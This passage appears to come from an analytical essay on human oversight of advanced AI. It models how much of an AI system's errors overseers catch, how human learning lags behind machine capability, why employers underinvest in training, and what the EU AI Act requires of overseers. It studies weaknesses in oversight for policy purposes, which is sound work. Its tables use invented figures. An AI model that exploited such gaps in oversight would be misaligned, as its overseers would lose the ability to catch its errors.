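The size of the capability gap only partly explains how well people learn from an AI system or catch its mistakes. Grandmasters learned from AlphaZero even though it was far stronger than they were. The mammogram readers knew enough to find most of the cancers their AI had missed, but they still overlooked many of them. In the oversight games between language models, where researchers could compare many pairs of models on the same task, a larger gap did make success less likely. Plausibly, the gap limits what people can understand, while time, volume and habits of trust determine how much of that understanding they use.

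Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five features, especially because the features tend to occur together. Chess has checkable moves, plenty of time, constant practice and little output, which makes it an unusually favourable place to test extraction. In code review at a busy company, the output is larger and harder to check, and reviewers have less time and practice.

### How three factors multiply

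A simple model helps to show how much extraction could contribute. Oversight capacity is the product of three terms:

oversight capacity = *u* × *n* × *r*.

Here *u* is the share of the system's consequential errors that its overseers could understand, *n* is the chance that they notice such an error in work they review, and *r* is the share of output they review. The first three steps of the argument affect *u*, and the fourth depends on *n* and *r*. The numbers below are invented.

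| | *u* | *n* | *r* | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system advances | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% |
| After it advances and output doubles | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | about 6% |
| The same, with extraction | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | about 8% |

When the system advances, more of its errors involve ideas that the experts do not know, so *u* falls. The same number of reviewers faces twice the output, so *r* halves. With extraction, the experts come to understand 30 per cent of the errors they otherwise would not (0.15 out of 0.50), as would happen if extraction, learning and retention each succeeded about two-thirds of the time. Overseers then catch nearly a third more errors than they would without extraction, but far fewer than they caught at the start.

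Even if perfect extraction let experts understand every error, they would catch only 12.5 per cent (1 × 0.5 × 0.25), not the original 20 per cent. Hiring enough reviewers to bring *r* back to 0.5, with no extraction, would result in the same share being caught. Hiring those reviewers and also raising *u* to 0.65 would bring it to about 16 per cent.

Extraction can also lower *r*, because the experts who study the system are often the ones who review its work. In this example, if studying took up more than about 23 per cent of their reviewing time, they would catch fewer errors than if they had never studied the system. The loss would be smaller if they learned where the system tends to fail and reviewed those outputs first. If the quarter of output they reviewed contained half of the errors, they would catch about 16 per cent of all errors, twice as many as they would by choosing outputs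 at random.

The middle term involves a further difficulty, because an overseer has to act on an error as well as notice it. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) describes an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which 80.7 per cent of participants detected errors in an AI's biased recommendations but continued to follow its advice. Lovett suggests that they may have sensed something was wrong without knowing enough to say what, or that they may have treated the system as an authority. Teaching them the subject would help in the first situation but might do little in the second.

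Participants also reproduced the AI's biases after the experimenters took it away, much as a generation of Go players might inherit errors. Such inherited biases would reduce *n* for the errors that overseers most need to catch.

Oversight capacity can fall without causing more harm if the system also makes fewer errors. Suppose the system originally made 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and 40 of them got past its overseers. After output doubled, without extraction, 40 errors would still get through if the error rate fell from 5 per cent to about 2.1 per cent. If the rate fell further, users would be better off despite the weaker oversight, provided the remaining errors were no more serious. But the weaker oversight would leave them more exposed if a later version began to fail more often, since few people would notice.

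### A race between discovery and learning

The model covers a single advance, but systems keep improving. Suppose a system starts with 100 machine-only concepts and the number grows by 50 per cent a year, while people learn 20 a year. To keep the comparison simple, a concept stays in the total after people have learned it. After *t* years, the share they have learned is

20*t*/(100 × 1.5*ᵗ*).

| Year | Concepts | Learned by people | Share learned |
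|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 20 | 13.3% |
| 2 | 225 | 40 | 17.8% |
| 3 | 338 | 60 | 17.8% |
| 5 | 759 | 100 | 13.2% |
| 10 | 5,767 | 200 | 3.5% |

People know more concepts every year, but their share of the total rises only for the first two years and shrinks after the third. Teaching them twice as fast would double the share at every point, to about 7 per cent in year ten, but the share would peak at the same time, because the timing depends only on how fast the number of concepts grows.

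The result therefore depends heavily on that growth rate. At 10 per cent a year instead of 50, people would know about 77 per cent of the concepts in year ten. If the system gained a steady 50 concepts a year, they would know a third. If better tools made people's learning also grow by 50 per cent a year, starting from 20 concepts in the first year, their share would rise towards 40 per cent. Forgetting would lower the share. If people lost 10 per cent of what they knew each year, they would know about 2.3 per cent of the concepts in year ten.

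Nobody has measured these rates. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute because a system can score higher by calculating further or making fewer mistakes, without acquiring new concepts.

The results depend most on the assumption that every concept is equally useful for catching errors. Suppose instead that a tenth of the concepts lie behind 80 per cent of the errors that need machine-only knowledge, and that people learn those concepts first. They would keep up with all the important concepts for four years. In year ten they would know about 30 per cent of the important concepts, enough to understand roughly 24 per cent of these errors, compared with 3.5 per cent if every concept mattered equally. This makes choosing what to teach at least as valuable as teaching faster.

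Choosing well requires knowing which concepts lie behind serious errors, and overseers would often find that out only after an error had done damage. The concepts easiest to extract may also be the least useful, since they are probably closest to what people already know. In that case, even 3.5 per cent would be too optimistic. Learning the machine's concepts would not expose some errors, such as KataGo's, because they occur when the machine lacks an idea that people have.

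The race also suggests that the earlier example overstated what extraction can achieve. Raising *u* from 0.5 to 0.65 requires people to learn 30 per cent of what they lack, but with equal concepts the share they have learned never exceeds about 18 per cent. At that peak, *u* would be 0.59 and they would catch about 7.4 per cent of errors. By year ten they would catch about 6.5 per cent, barely more than with no extraction, even if ordinary human knowledge still covered half of the errors.

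### Why employers underinvest

Teaching experts and giving them time to practise costs money, and the employer that pays may not be the one that benefits. Lovett compares a profession's experts to a common pasture. Any organization can hire them, whether or not it has trained anyone, so each has a reason to leave the training to others.

The economist Gary Becker distinguished skills useful only to a worker's current employer from general skills the worker can take elsewhere. Employers have less reason to pay for general skills, because a competitor can hire the person they trained. The knowledge that lets a radiologist or an engineer judge an AI's output is mostly general.

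Employers have trained people anyway, largely because they needed somebody to do the simpler work. Juniors learned by doing it, which replenished the supply of skilled workers as a side effect. Lovett argues that AI can now end this arrangement by doing the simpler work itself.

Suppose training a junior costs an employer €100,000 and the skill will later be worth €150,000 to whoever employs that person. The junior has a 60 per cent chance of leaving before the employer benefits, so the employer expects to gain only €60,000 from the skill. If the junior also does €50,000 worth of useful work while learning, the expected total is €110,000, which is more than the training costs. If an AI does that work for almost nothing, the total falls to €60,000 and the employer stops training juniors, although the skill is still worth more than it costs. Trainees could make up the difference by accepting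 lower pay, but few could afford such a large cut.

The damage would take years to appear. Lovett points out that if organizations stopped hiring juniors in 2023, they could still recruit experienced people whom others had trained between 2003 and 2020. He expects the shortage would emerge between 2030 and 2045.

Some early evidence suggests that juniors are missing out on jobs. Lovett cites US payroll data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers between October 2022 and September 2025. Employment of those aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8 per cent. However, these figures don't measure skills, and the people who missed out may have learned the same skills elsewhere.

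Lovett calls the depletion of whole professions a prediction and reports contrary evidence. A Danish study found that generative AI had no effect on earnings or recorded hours in its first two years. In a medical trial, doctors who had to engage actively with an AI's reasoning maintained or improved their diagnostic performance. But he treats the loss of unaided skill among people who use AI as established, citing the Polish colonoscopy study. That is too strong, because the Japanese and Norwegian studies found no decline.

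In *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of the same problem, the possibility of collapse depends on quantities that researchers still have to calibrate. Whatever those quantities turn out to be, the paper favours better ways of pooling knowledge that people have validated over making AI less precise, which would require developers to sabotage their own products.

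Extraction has the same funding problem. If one hospital paid researchers to find out what its diagnostic software had learned and published a course on the findings, every other hospital could use the course. The software's developer could spread the cost over all its customers, but it has little commercial reason to teach them where its product fails.

Lovett suggests training subsidies, tax credits for firms that keep developing junior staff, and credentials for people who can work without AI. Professional associations could also require periodic tests with the AI switched off. He presents these as hypotheses and expects software engineering and financial analysis to be more vulnerable than medicine, where regulation already requires supervised practice.

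### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act makes some companies responsible for the competence of the people who oversee their AI systems. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI in certain regulated products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under draft guidelines from the European Commission, human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems and does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

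Article 14 applies to *providers*, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
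- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires *deployers*, the organizations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support those people, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article leaves deployers free to organize their own resources for this purpose.

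These rules do not apply yet because a set of amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them, citing delayed technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. Under the final text, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For some products, the Commission can also limit requirements, including those in Article 14, where other EU law protects people at least as well.

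Neither article specifies how much competence is enough or what share of errors an overseer should catch. In the model, a duty to understand the system's limits could raise *u*, and awareness of automation bias could raise *n*. But the participants in Vicente and Matute's experiment noticed errors and followed the advice anyway, so awareness may have little effect. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes an uneven division of responsibility for reducing the bias. Article 14 requires providers to make awareness possible, while Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

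The articles mostly do not address *r* either. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If two people each independently caught half of the false matches, together they would catch 75 per cent. The law can exempt uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum where this rule is considered disproportionate.

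Weak evidence of competence may also become normal. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organizational chart. Testing the people on the chart with planted errors would give better evidence, because it would show whether they can recognize a fault and act on it.

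The amendments also loosened a broader duty in Article 4, which had required organizations to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. Organizations must now support the development of that literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. AI literacy is also different from knowledge of a field. For example, a radiologist can know that models make confident mistakes and still be unable to recognize a cancer that a model has missed.

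Writing ordinary commercial software is not among the listed high-risk uses, so these duties will not cover most of the code review to which people now pay less attention. Where the duties do apply, an organization can meet Article 26 by hiring experienced people trained elsewhere, and neither article requires it to train their successors.
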